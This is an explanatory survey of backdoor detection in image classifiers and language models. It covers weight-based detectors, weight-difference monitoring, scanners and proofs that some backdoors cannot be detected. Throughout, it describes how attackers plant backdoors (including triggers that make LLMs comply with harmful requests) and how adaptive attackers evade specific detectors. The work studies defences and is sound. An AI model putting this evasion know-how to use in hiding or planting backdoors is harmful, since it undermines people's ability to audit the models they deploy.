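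To judge whether the highest average stands out, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample. If w<sub>1</sub> is the highest average weight, w<sub>2</sub> the second highest and w<sub>min</sub> the lowest, then

Q = (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>2</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> − w<sub>min</sub>).

Suppose eight classes have average weights of −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −2 and 10, in thousandths. Q is then 12/19, or 0.63. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence, so the test flags the model and identifies the last class as the target. The defender needs no pictures, queries or clean models. But if the backdoor had a second target with an average of 9 instead of −2, Q would be only 1/19 and the model would pass.

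Fields and colleagues tried the test on 502 clean and 174 backdoored models from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Models triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. At a false alarm rate of 9%, the test missed 16.3% of them according to the paper's table, but 2% according to its text. On road signs, the test separated 20 clean models from 40 backdoored ones without error.

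The test missed a backdoored model that estimates people's ages. The target's average weight had risen compared with a clean version of the model, but it had started so low that it still didn't stand out. A buyer with the clean version could have seen the rise. This is one reason to compare weights when the original model is available, as it often is for language models.

An attacker who knows about the test can train the model to keep the target class's average weight close to those of the other classes. When Fields and colleagues did this with a road-sign classifier, the outlier disappeared. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. The training also shifted many of the target class's weights to the same small negative value. Plotting the weights would have revealed this new trace, but an attacker who expected this check could presumably hide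 it too.

### Stealthy attacks and defences that change the weights

Many attackers try to hide the trigger in the picture or make triggered pictures look ordinary in the network's internal features. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, first released in January 2025, tested whether such attacks also survive defences that work on the weights. It covers 12 attacks and nine defences. Four defences (FP, ANP, CLP and RNP) prune the network, which means switching off suspicious neurons. The other five (ordinary fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF(U)) train it further. All nine try to repair the model but do not determine whether it had a backdoor.

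CLP needs only the weights. It examines channels, the groups of weights in a convolutional network that each detect one feature across the image. A trigger is a small change to the input that has a large effect on the output, so the channels that respond to it should be unusually sensitive. CLP measures this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a channel's output can change per unit of change in its input. For a simple weighted sum, this constant is the length of the weight vector. In the corner-pixel example, the backdoor raised it from 2.8 to 6.6.

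For each channel, CLP calculates an upper limit on this constant. It then switches off every channel whose limit exceeds the layer's average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. If a layer has 63 channels with a limit of 1 and one with a limit of 3, the average is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25. A cutoff three standard deviations above the average is then about 1.8, so CLP removes only the last channel.

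FT-SAM retrains the model on a small set of clean pictures in a way that reduces unusually large weights. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 for eight of the attacks, before and after each of these two defences.

| Attack | Designed to hide in | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | – | 100% | 49.0% | 2.8% |
| Blended | – | 100% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Inputs | 99.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
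| Input-Aware | Inputs | 97.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Narcissus | Inputs and labels | 99.6% | 97.8% | 24.0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | Features | 99.7% | 99.6% | 22.4% |
| DFST | Features | 100% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| SSDT | Features | 90.3% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate of all 12 attacks to 24% or less and lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. CLP brought the success rate of nine of them below 10%. It was less effective against the crude BadNets patch than against the nearly invisible WaNet warp. The paper suggests that a trigger that barely changes the pixels has to produce a stronger effect inside the network, which makes it easier to detect.

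*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* located the backdoors by measuring how much each neuron's output changed when the trigger appeared. In the backdoored models, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. Switching those neurons off removed the backdoor from all ten attacks in this test while keeping accuracy high. This confirms that these backdoors depend on a small and separable part of the network. A buyer can't repeat the measurement, because it requires the trigger.

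The results are weaker on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where one attack, AdvDoor, kept an ASR of at least 61% after each of the three defences tried. The paper counts an attack as defeated once its ASR falls below 60%, which favours the defences. It also presents its own attack, designed with such defences in mind, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons and survives all nine defences.

A buyer could apply FT-SAM to every model she receives without first deciding whether it is suspicious. But she couldn't check that the repair had worked, because she doesn't have the trigger, and she would learn nothing about the supplier.

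### BARBIE: which internal representation wins

*BARBIE*, a detector that Zhang, Bai and colleagues presented in February 2025, aims to decide whether a network is backdoored. It splits the network near the middle. The first half turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and the second half turns that list into class scores. BARBIE uses only the second half to measure how strongly the representation of one class dominates that of another.

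Let v<sub>b</sub> and v<sub>k</sub> be representations that the second half assigns to classes b and k. The relative competition score from b to k is the smallest share β for which the mixture

(1 − β) · v<sub>b</sub> + β · v<sub>k</sub>

belongs to class k. Suppose the second half simply adds up weighted values, v<sub>b</sub> favours b over k by 4, and v<sub>k</sub> favours k over b by 6. In the mixture, b leads by 4 − 10β, so the score is 0.4. If a backdoor made v<sub>b</sub> favour b by 14, the lead would be 14 − 20β and the score would rise to 0.7.

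A backdoor can raise or lower the score. In a first test with known triggers, two classes of a clean CIFAR-10 model had average scores of 0.52 and 0.44. The target class averaged 0.65 in a model with a patch backdoor, but only 0.17 in one with Input-Aware triggers, which differ from picture to picture. Zhang and colleagues think each of these triggers has little effect on pictures other than the one it was made for. A detector therefore has to check for unusually low scores as well as high ones.

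Since the defender has no triggered pictures, the program searches for representations directly. For each class, it finds one representation that the second half assigns to that class with high confidence, and another that also suppresses the other classes. The latter should make a backdoor's contribution clearer. The program then calculates the competition score for every ordered pair of classes (90 pairs for ten classes) and uses these scores to derive other indicators, such as the average for each class and the spread of all the scores.

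Clean models supply the normal range for each indicator. Zhang and colleagues used 60 per dataset, with the same architecture as the suspect model. If each range ran from the lowest to the highest value among n clean models, a new clean model would fall outside a given range with probability 2/(n + 1), or 3.3% for 60 models. These errors add up across the many indicators, and with such ranges the program wrongly flagged 16% to 22% of clean models. Zhang and colleagues therefore widened the ranges, more so for indicators that vary a lot, which reduced false alarms to between 0.3% and 3.7%.

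BARBIE detected at least 99.9% of models with Input-Aware backdoors on all four datasets, whether the backdoor had one target or many. Neural Cleanse found at most 28% of them. BARBIE also found at least 99.6% of models with Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, two earlier attacks designed to hide the difference between triggered and clean pictures inside the network. It did worst on some backdoors that act on only one source class, detecting as few as 84% of the models.

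Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks against their own method. One makes the internal representations of triggered pictures resemble those of clean pictures from the target class, and the other scatters them so that the search is less likely to find them. BARBIE still detected at least 99.7% of the models. But neither attack trains the model to keep its competition scores within the normal ranges, which is what an attacker who knew the method would most obviously try. MM-BD failed against an attacker who directly targeted its statistic, and BARBIE hasn't been tested against an equivalent attack.

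Oddly, BARBIE also detected these models more reliably than some with simple backdoors. The extra training objectives may themselves have made these models differ from the clean ones, so BARBIE may partly be detecting unusual training.

The defender can inspect a model without any pictures, but someone must have the training data to produce the 60 clean models. Zhang and colleagues also tried clean models trained for other tasks. When they used models trained on pictures of clothes as the reference for CIFAR-10, average detection fell to 79%, with 5.7% false alarms, even after they loosened the settings.

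### A scan that takes a millisecond

In May 2026, Yu, Fang and colleagues returned to the final layer with DFBScanner, a detector described in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. They found that the average weight alone, the signal used in Trojan Signatures, is unreliable because a backdoored network may not give the target class larger weights overall. It may instead adjust only the few weights that respond to the trigger, or raise the target's bias. In one of their models with a Blended backdoor, the target's weights were not clearly higher overall, but its bias was the largest of any class.

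DFBScanner uses 62 indicators for each class, including the average and spread of its weights, the length of its weight vector, its bias, and how much the direction of its weight vector differs from those of the other classes. Summaries such as the average and the length don't depend on the order of the features, so they are easier to compare between models than the weights themselves.

The program averages a selection of these indicators into one score per class, then uses cosine similarity to compare the scores with the average scores from clean models. Suppose the clean averages for four classes are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) and the suspect's scores are (0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5). The similarity is 0.89. If clean models normally reach 0.98 and the threshold is 0.95, the program flags the suspect and identifies the third class, which has the highest score, as the target.

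Yu and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models across four datasets and 12 architectures. They tuned the rival methods' thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Youden's J | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | 0.96 | 1.06 ms |
| Trojan Signatures | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.53 | 0.23 ms |
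| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.0% | 0.29 | 1.7 hours |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 0.17 | 7.6 minutes |

On the full collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones. The headline false alarm rate of 0.95%, based on two errors in 210 models, is therefore probably too low. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 100% for two of the six architectures but only 66% for a small convolutional network. DFBScanner also detected all 120 models in which every class was a target, because it compares the suspect with clean models.

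BARBIE's false alarm rate of 59% is far above the 0.3% to 3.7% reported in its own paper. Yu and colleagues suggest that their clean models vary more because they trained each from scratch with a different random seed. The size of the reference set may also matter. Yu and colleagues had 160 clean reference models for 18 combinations of dataset and architecture, about nine each, compared with 60 in the original tests. With nine models, a new clean model has a 20% chance of falling outside the reference range for any given indicator, before that range is widened. Zhang and colleagues had already found that false alarms rise sharply with fewer reference models.

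The millisecond running time does not include preparation. Yu and colleagues also trained 864 backdoored models to choose the indicators and thresholds, so the total computation is closer to MNTD's than the running time suggests. A marketplace with many models for the same task might avoid some of this preparation by comparing them with one another. A test of this idea mixed one to three backdoored models with 11 to 25 clean ones of the same kind. With three backdoored models per group, the program found 51 of 54 and wrongly flagged none of the 382 clean models.

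Yu and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers. The first kept the weights and biases of all classes close together, which reduced detection to 65% on CIFAR-10 and 57% on road signs and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. The second kept the final layer the same as a clean model's, which forced the backdoor into earlier layers and reduced detection to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on road signs. Accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points and ASR by 8 to 9 points, but an attacker would probably accept these losses if the backdoor still worked most of the time.

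### Access and adaptive attackers

All of these methods require the model's weights, which a remote service doesn't reveal. Model X-ray and the mystery-shopping comparison need only test pictures and the model's outputs on them, while the weight-based detectors can inspect a model without any pictures.

| Detector | Access to the suspect | Reference models | Result against an attacker who knew the method |
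|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Signatures | Final-layer weights | None | Evaded, with a loss of 1.8 points of accuracy |
| BARBIE | Weights of the second half | 60 clean | At least 99.7% detected, but no attack on the score itself |
| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights and biases | Clean and backdoored, or a group of similar models | 57% to 65% detected, or 2.5% to 12% with a clean final layer |

The two final-layer detectors need the least computation and are the easiest to evade, because an attacker has to disguise only one small part of the network. Yu and colleagues propose inspecting earlier layers as well. BARBIE already covers about half the network, so it might catch a backdoor that leaves the final layer clean, although nobody has reported testing it on models with such backdoors. Inspecting more layers gives the attacker more to disguise, but it can't guarantee detection, because some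 backdoors are provably hard to find even with access to every weight.

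## Comparing language models with the models they were built from

Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest trigger that makes an image classifier choose each class. A defender can't do the same for every answer a language model could write, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion answers of just two tokens. She also has to guess what the attacker wants, which could be insecure code, insults or help with a crime.

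Most suppliers of language models take a published model, called the base model, and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one base model, Llama-2 7B, on the public repository Hugging Face. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights instead of random ones, so subtracting those weights from the fine-tuned model's weights shows exactly what the supplier changed.

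### Text classifiers: how far a small change spreads

Some language models only sort text, for example into toxic and harmless comments, so they still have classes to inspect. But they often have only two to four, too few for a good outlier test. The trigger can also be a poetic style, an unusual sentence structure or a continuation written by another language model, rather than a fixed word. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) calls these dynamic triggers. Its detector looks for such backdoors by changing the model's weights instead of its input, and it needs no base model.

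For every ordered pair of classes, such as toxic to harmless, the program collects up to 500 ordinary texts that the suspect model confidently assigns to the first class. It uses about 80 of them to search for a small change to one attention layer (a part of the network that relates words to one another) that makes the model assign these texts to the second class. The program limits the size of the change because a large enough one would make any model give every text the same label. It also lets the change affect only ten token positions, so that the search doesn't fit these texts too closely.

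The program then runs the altered model on the remaining texts and calculates how far the second class's logit leads the best other logit. It sorts these leads into bins 0.5 wide. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of texts in bin i, the entropy is

H = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>.

The entropy is ln 3, or 1.10, when the leads are spread evenly over three bins, and ln 18, or 2.89, when they are spread evenly over 18. A low entropy means the change affected nearly all the texts alike. The program flags the model if the lowest entropy for any pair is below 2.0. In one example, a toxicity classifier with a style backdoor scored 1.11 and a clean one scored 2.89.

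The change generalises further in a backdoored model because a backdoor has to override the content of any text containing the trigger. Zeng and colleagues argue that the network learns to do this through a group of neurons that are inactive on ordinary text and dominate the output when the trigger appears. A small weight change can activate these neurons without the trigger, and that change then works on almost any text. A clean model has no such group, so the search has to exploit peculiarities of the 80 texts that the other texts may not share.

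They also prove a version of this for a very simple network. In a weighted sum, changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the input, so if a small trigger flips the label, a small rotation of the weights can too. Suppose the trigger shifts the input by 10% of the length of a class's average input. Under the theorem's assumptions, changing the backdoored model's weights by about 14% is enough to flip the labels of most clean texts, while no change of that size does this to a clean model.

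For the main test, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models detected when the trigger worked on every source class, averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset. PICCOLO and DBS search for trigger words, while FreeEagle and MM-BD were adapted from methods for image classifiers.

| Detector | Machine-written continuation | Style | Sentence structure |
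|---|---|---|---|
| CLIBE | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| DBS | 68 | 25 | 20 |
| FreeEagle | 43 | 47 | 52 |
| PICCOLO | 38 | 13 | 29 |
| MM-BD | 18 | 15 | 19 |

CLIBE wrongly flagged about 3% of the clean models. It did less well when the backdoor worked only on inputs from one source class, detecting 96% of style backdoors but 58% of those based on sentence structure.

Zeng and colleagues also tested CLIBE against attackers who knew how it worked. It still found 97% of the backdoored models when attackers kept the inspected layer clean. When attackers varied the model's confidence on triggered texts, detection stayed above 90% for two kinds of trigger and averaged over 70% for triggers based on sentence structure. But none of these attackers trained the model directly to resist the weight change, which would be the closest equivalent of the attack that defeated MM-BD.

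Zeng and colleagues then scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face. CLIBE flagged three, and two seemed harmless in further tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with over 190,000 downloads in a month, scored 1.1 and misclassified 96% of test texts when a machine-written continuation was added. They suspect a backdoor. If they are right, the classifier would be an exception to Reese and colleagues' finding that hidden triggers have not turned up in real use. But the test shows only that the weakness exists, and a badly trained classifier might also misclassify an insult followed by harmless sentences.

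The method extends to models that write text if the defender can specify what misbehaviour to look for. Zeng and colleagues attached a toxicity classifier to the model's output and searched for a weight change that made the text toxic. In tests on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this detected 80% to 100% of backdoored models, with at most 5% false alarms. The slides for their 2025 talk on *CLIBE* list backdoors that always produce one fixed text as a hard case.

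### How intensely the attacker trains the backdoor

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors they planted with ordinary training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors that the attacker trains more or less intensely than usual. Their conservative training uses less poisoned data and changes the model more gently, while their aggressive training continues long after the backdoor works.

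Yan and colleagues tested PICCOLO, DBS and a classifier trained on weight statistics from a pool of clean and backdoored models. On 140 models from the TrojAI competition, these detected 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models, respectively. They then trained their own RoBERTa models on two datasets with three kinds of trigger. Both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the pool-trained classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

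The attacker loses little by changing the training intensity. Accuracy on clean text was between 91% and 95% at every intensity. The backdoors worked on 74% to 91% of triggered texts with conservative training, 75% to 100% with aggressive training, and 75% to 98% with ordinary training.

After conservative training, a detector's search can reach the real trigger and still reject it because the model's loss there is high. Yan and colleagues report a loss of about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training. The 5.0 is hard to interpret as an average per text, because with two classes every successful attack has a loss below 0.7, and most attacks succeeded. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, and there is almost no gradient nearby to guide the search. Gradient Shaping creates a similar problem for image detectors.

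Aggressive training also moves the weights unusually far from a clean model's, which causes errors in a classifier trained on ordinary backdoors. The same shift might help a detector that measures distance from the base model, although Yan and colleagues don't test one.

Other results on weak training are less alarming. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the share of poisoned texts from 10% to 1%, CLIBE still found 80% of the backdoored models, while the attack success rate fell from 97% to 85%. The TrojAI programme's tests on weak backdoors, mentioned earlier, had mixed results. Neither test covers aggressive training, so the 2024 finding on that, which was the more surprising one, is still based on one architecture and two datasets.

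### Monitoring along the changed weights

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and look for the main directions of change. For one layer, the difference is

ΔW = W<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − W<sub>base</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> σ<sub>i</sub> u<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>.

This is a singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple parts ordered by size. Each part takes the layer input's component along v<sub>i</sub>, multiplies it by σ<sub>i</sub>, and adds that much of u<sub>i</sub> to the output. If σ<sub>1</sub> is 5 and an input has a component of 0.8 along v<sub>1</sub>, fine-tuning has shifted the output by 4 along u<sub>1</sub>. A large σ therefore indicates a response that the supplier strengthened or added.

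The program, WeightWatch, keeps the 20 largest output directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary traffic, it measures the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It flags any text that produces a value outside a recorded range, then widens the range to include that value.

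After n − 1 ordinary texts, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a record high or low in any one direction. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on that text is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 texts. The false alarm rates in the backdoor tests were all below 1%.

The test backdoors made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan fully fine-tuned 45 models with three kinds of trigger. WeightWatch flagged 100% of the triggered conversations for two kinds and 93% for the third. On five models that other researchers had poisoned during training on human feedback, it flagged 99.8%. It also flagged every triggered conversation in four of five published models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices.

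In the fifth, it flagged only 67%, which the headline range of 93% to 100% omits. Zhong and Raghunathan think this happened because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which ordinary users also type, so triggered texts had already widened the normal range. Detection was much better with other trigger words. An attacker could deliberately choose common words, but ordinary users would then set off the backdoor and might expose it.

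WeightWatch can detect a trigger only when someone uses it. Like STRIP for images, it therefore helps an operator more than a buyer who has to judge the model before using it.

Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and had another language model describe the texts that scored highest and lowest along each direction. The descriptions revealed habits, such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji, that further tests confirmed. They then compared the directions found in OLMo, whose training data are public, with the topics in those data. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% of the sampled data and appeared in three directions, while political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% and appeared in none. In varied data, then, a topic's share doesn't reliably predict whether it will appear in a direction, so a buyer who finds no direction for a topic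 has only weak evidence that the supplier didn't train on it.

### Traces on unrelated text

Another approach compares the two models' internal activations on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave each pair of models 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

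δ<sub>j</sub> = average of (h<sub>fine-tuned, j</sub> − h<sub>base, j</sub>),

where h is the list of activations in the middle layer. They then used a technique called Patchscope to find the words that the model associates with this difference. They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. One model had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. Asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

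To test how informative these traces are, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and included models trained on false facts, bad advice or a secret word. With the traces and five questions to each pair of models, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the models. Without the traces, it identified only 39%, even with 50 questions. It got most of the details right for 30% of models with the traces and 1% without them.

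Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can reduce its errors through a constant bias toward baking, which is present even when it processes other text. Removing the difference made the models worse on their fine-tuning texts but improved two of the three tested models on ordinary text, which supports this explanation.

More varied training data weakened this habit, as expected. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of both, the agent no longer identified the topic reliably. The models also learned the false facts less well, particularly one small Llama model. Broad chat training left little or no trace.

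None of the 33 models had a hidden trigger, but the results are discouraging for using this method to find one. The traces had largely disappeared at a one-to-one mix, and a dataset with 10% poison has nine ordinary examples for every poisoned one. The mixtures aren't directly comparable, because poisoned examples share an exact trigger and the ordinary ones may all belong to one task. But an average over random text would probably reflect that task more than a rare exception to it. Detection is easier for WeightWatch because its input includes the triggered text.

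### Scanners for open-weight models in 2026

Several scanners published in 2026 try to find the trigger before anyone uses it. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack samples text from the suspect model without a prompt, which can reveal the trigger if the model has memorised its poisoned training examples and repeats them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with backdoors that produce insecure code.

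This approach depends on the trigger appearing in the samples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this dependence on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it, because it mentioned Harry Potter without the obsessive tone. A score that compares the suspect with a second model made this text stand out, so an investigator could use the comparison to decide where to look.

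Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned weights, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors the top token was part of the trigger. Both architectures tested had about 360 million parameters or fewer. In eight models trained to resist the method, the trigger still ranked first at some place in the network, but another token had the highest score overall, so a defender who didn't know which place to trust would get the wrong answer.

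*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents Neural Sentinel, a scanner that can use a reference model but doesn't require one. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Youden's J is 0.8 if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, and 0 if both labels do. A buyer could use the scanner to decide which models to examine first, but it didn't clear any of the clean ones. It was developed on these same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

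### When the base model is missing or untrusted

Subtracting the base model also removes any backdoor that the base model already had. Suppose its weights are W + B, where B is the part that produces a backdoor, and fine-tuning adds F. The difference is then

(W + B + F) − (W + B) = F,

which contains no sign of B. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either, as Gu and colleagues found when a traffic-sign backdoor partly survived retraining. A comparison can clear the supplier who did the fine-tuning while leaving the buyer with a backdoored model.

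Many chat models are fine-tuned from an earlier model trained only to continue text. Minder and colleagues compared ten models trained on false facts with these earlier models instead of with the chat models, and the agent did about equally well. A buyer who distrusts the chat model but trusts the earlier one could therefore still make a comparison, at least for narrow fine-tuning. But the difference would also include all the chat training, which might hide a subtler change.

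If no earlier version is public, the buyer has to inspect the suspect alone. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their decomposition to the fine-tuned weights without subtracting anything. It detected every triggered text in some models but did little better than guessing in others, and a buyer who knows no triggers can't tell which kind of model she has. To train clean reference models, as Berta and colleagues do for small image classifiers, she would have to pay for several large language models to check one. If the model is offered through a service that keeps its weights private, she can't do either kind of subtraction, because she can see neither the weights nor the activations.

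## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Attackers who knew the detection method have evaded several detectors, but each experiment tested particular attacks against a particular detector. A proof can cover every detector, or every backdoor of a certain kind, if its assumptions hold.

### A limit on every detector

Suppose a buyer's model comes from either an honest supplier or a dishonest one. Training involves random choices, so each supplier could deliver many different models. Let C(m) be the probability that the honest supplier delivers model m, and B(m) the probability that the dishonest one does. A detector flags model m with some probability h(m). Its true positive rate is the sum of B(m) · h(m) over all models, and its false positive rate is the sum of C(m) · h(m). Youden's J is the difference, so

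J = Σ<sub>m</sub> [B(m) − C(m)] · h(m) ≤ Σ<sub>m</sub> max(B(m) − C(m), 0).

Flagging a model raises J only if the dishonest supplier is more likely to deliver it than the honest one, so the best detector flags exactly those models. The sum on the right is the total variation distance between B and C. If this distance is 0.1 and a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it can catch at most 15% of the backdoored ones. Backdoor distance applies the same formula to individual pairs of picture and label instead of whole models.

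For example, suppose all models fall into three groups, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the honest supplier's models and 50%, 30% and 20% of the dishonest one's. The distance between the two distributions is 0.1. The best detector flags the third group, which contains 20% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. Flagging a random half of that group reduces false alarms to 5% but catches only 10% of the backdoored models. A detector may therefore not reach the upper limit on its detection rate, which is 15% here (the 5% false alarm rate plus the distance).

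An inspector can't beat this limit, even with unlimited computing power and access to every weight. But the buyer can't calculate the limit, because she would have to know how both suppliers train their models.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, calculate a limit for an attacker who only poisons the data. Suppose there are N training examples, the attacker replaces each with probability γ, and the distance between clean and poisoned examples is d. Then

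J ≤ γ · N · d.

This limit applies to the training set and to any model trained on it in the standard way. Anyone with the training set could train a model and run the detector on it, so a detector can't do better with the model than with the data. With 50,000 pictures and 1% of them poisoned, γ · N is 500, and the limit guarantees that J is below 0.1 only if d is less than 0.0002. A bright sticker with a wrong label has a d of almost 1, which gives a limit of almost 500. That limit is uninformative because J can't exceed 1 anyway.

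### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler and colleagues also show that no single detector can work for every task and every attack if the number of possible examples is infinite, even when poisoned examples differ clearly from clean ones. For any detector, there is some task and attack on which it does essentially no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean examples, which is more than a buyer would have.

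The proof uses a task in which clean examples are drawn uniformly from a huge set. The attacker secretly picks a small part of that set and draws the poisoned examples uniformly from it. The two distributions are far apart, but the difference shows only when the same example appears twice, which hardly ever happens in a small training set. If the secret part holds a trillion examples and the training set has 50,000, J is at most about 0.0025.

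When the number of possible examples is finite, the training set has to reach a certain size before any such detector can work. Pichler and colleagues calculated this size for an error rate of 10%, requiring a distance of at least 0.999 between clean and poisoned examples:

| Dataset | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10<sup>5</sup> |
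| Adult (census records) | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| MNIST | 10<sup>942</sup> |
| CIFAR-10 | 10<sup>3697</sup> |

The figures for images are enormous because they count every possible array of pixels, and nearly all of these look like random noise. The problem is easier for a defender who knows roughly what photographs look like. The proof also defines a backdoor only by a difference in the training data. Its poisoned examples are ordinary members of the clean set, so the attacker's model does not ever have to misbehave.

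A separate example does include a harmful attack. The detector tested one statistic of a two-dimensional dataset, and the attacker knew which one. The attacker moved the classifier's decision boundary by poisoning about half of 150 examples, yet the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector that combined many statistics, or whose statistic was secret, would be harder to evade, but the example doesn't show how much harder.

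The theorem doesn't rule out detectors that make assumptions about the attack or the data, as all the practical detectors do. Neural Cleanse, for instance, assumes that the trigger is small and that most classes are clean. Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection without such assumptions is possible when there are very few possible examples, but the guarantee is weak. With only ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and no overlap between clean and poisoned examples, guaranteeing an error below 10% takes about 26,500 training examples. The detector in this proof also needs the training set, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a buyer who has only the model.

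### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

A model can contain all the information needed to expose its backdoor even when nobody can extract that information in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" in this sense. Similarly, someone could decipher an encrypted message by trying every key, but it would take too long.

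Their definition has a security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. An inspector is efficient if her running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspector, the difference between her chance of flagging a backdoored model and her chance of flagging a clean one shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. An efficient inspector's J is then practically zero for large n, even if the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is close to 1.

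They prove three results, each of which depends on an unproven but widely accepted assumption from cryptography or complexity theory:

| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to her queries | Models from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Weights, architecture and training data | Random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
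| Weights, architecture and training data | ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with many dimensions, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems being hard to solve. Sparse principal component analysis involves looking for a faint pattern in only a few of many variables.

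In the first result, the attacker can change the model's answer for any input by altering that input slightly, yet no efficient inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even if the inspector has the weights, so neither trigger inversion nor comparing outputs on test pictures can work. However, the result doesn't rule out that an inspector could notice something unusual in the network by reading the weights. It covers every query an efficient inspector could choose, whereas the proof by Sahabandu and colleagues about alternating retraining covers only one kind.

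The other two results also rule out detection from the weights, but for much simpler models. A random Fourier feature model has one hidden layer of cosine units with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. To plant a backdoor in such a model, the attacker needs to control only the random numbers and can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. Clean reference models trained the same way would therefore not help an efficient inspector.

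A buyer could choose the random numbers herself and ask for a cryptographic proof that the supplier used them and trained as agreed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this option, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The option also suits only a supplier who provides computing power, because a buyer who is paying for the supplier's expertise has no training procedure to check against.

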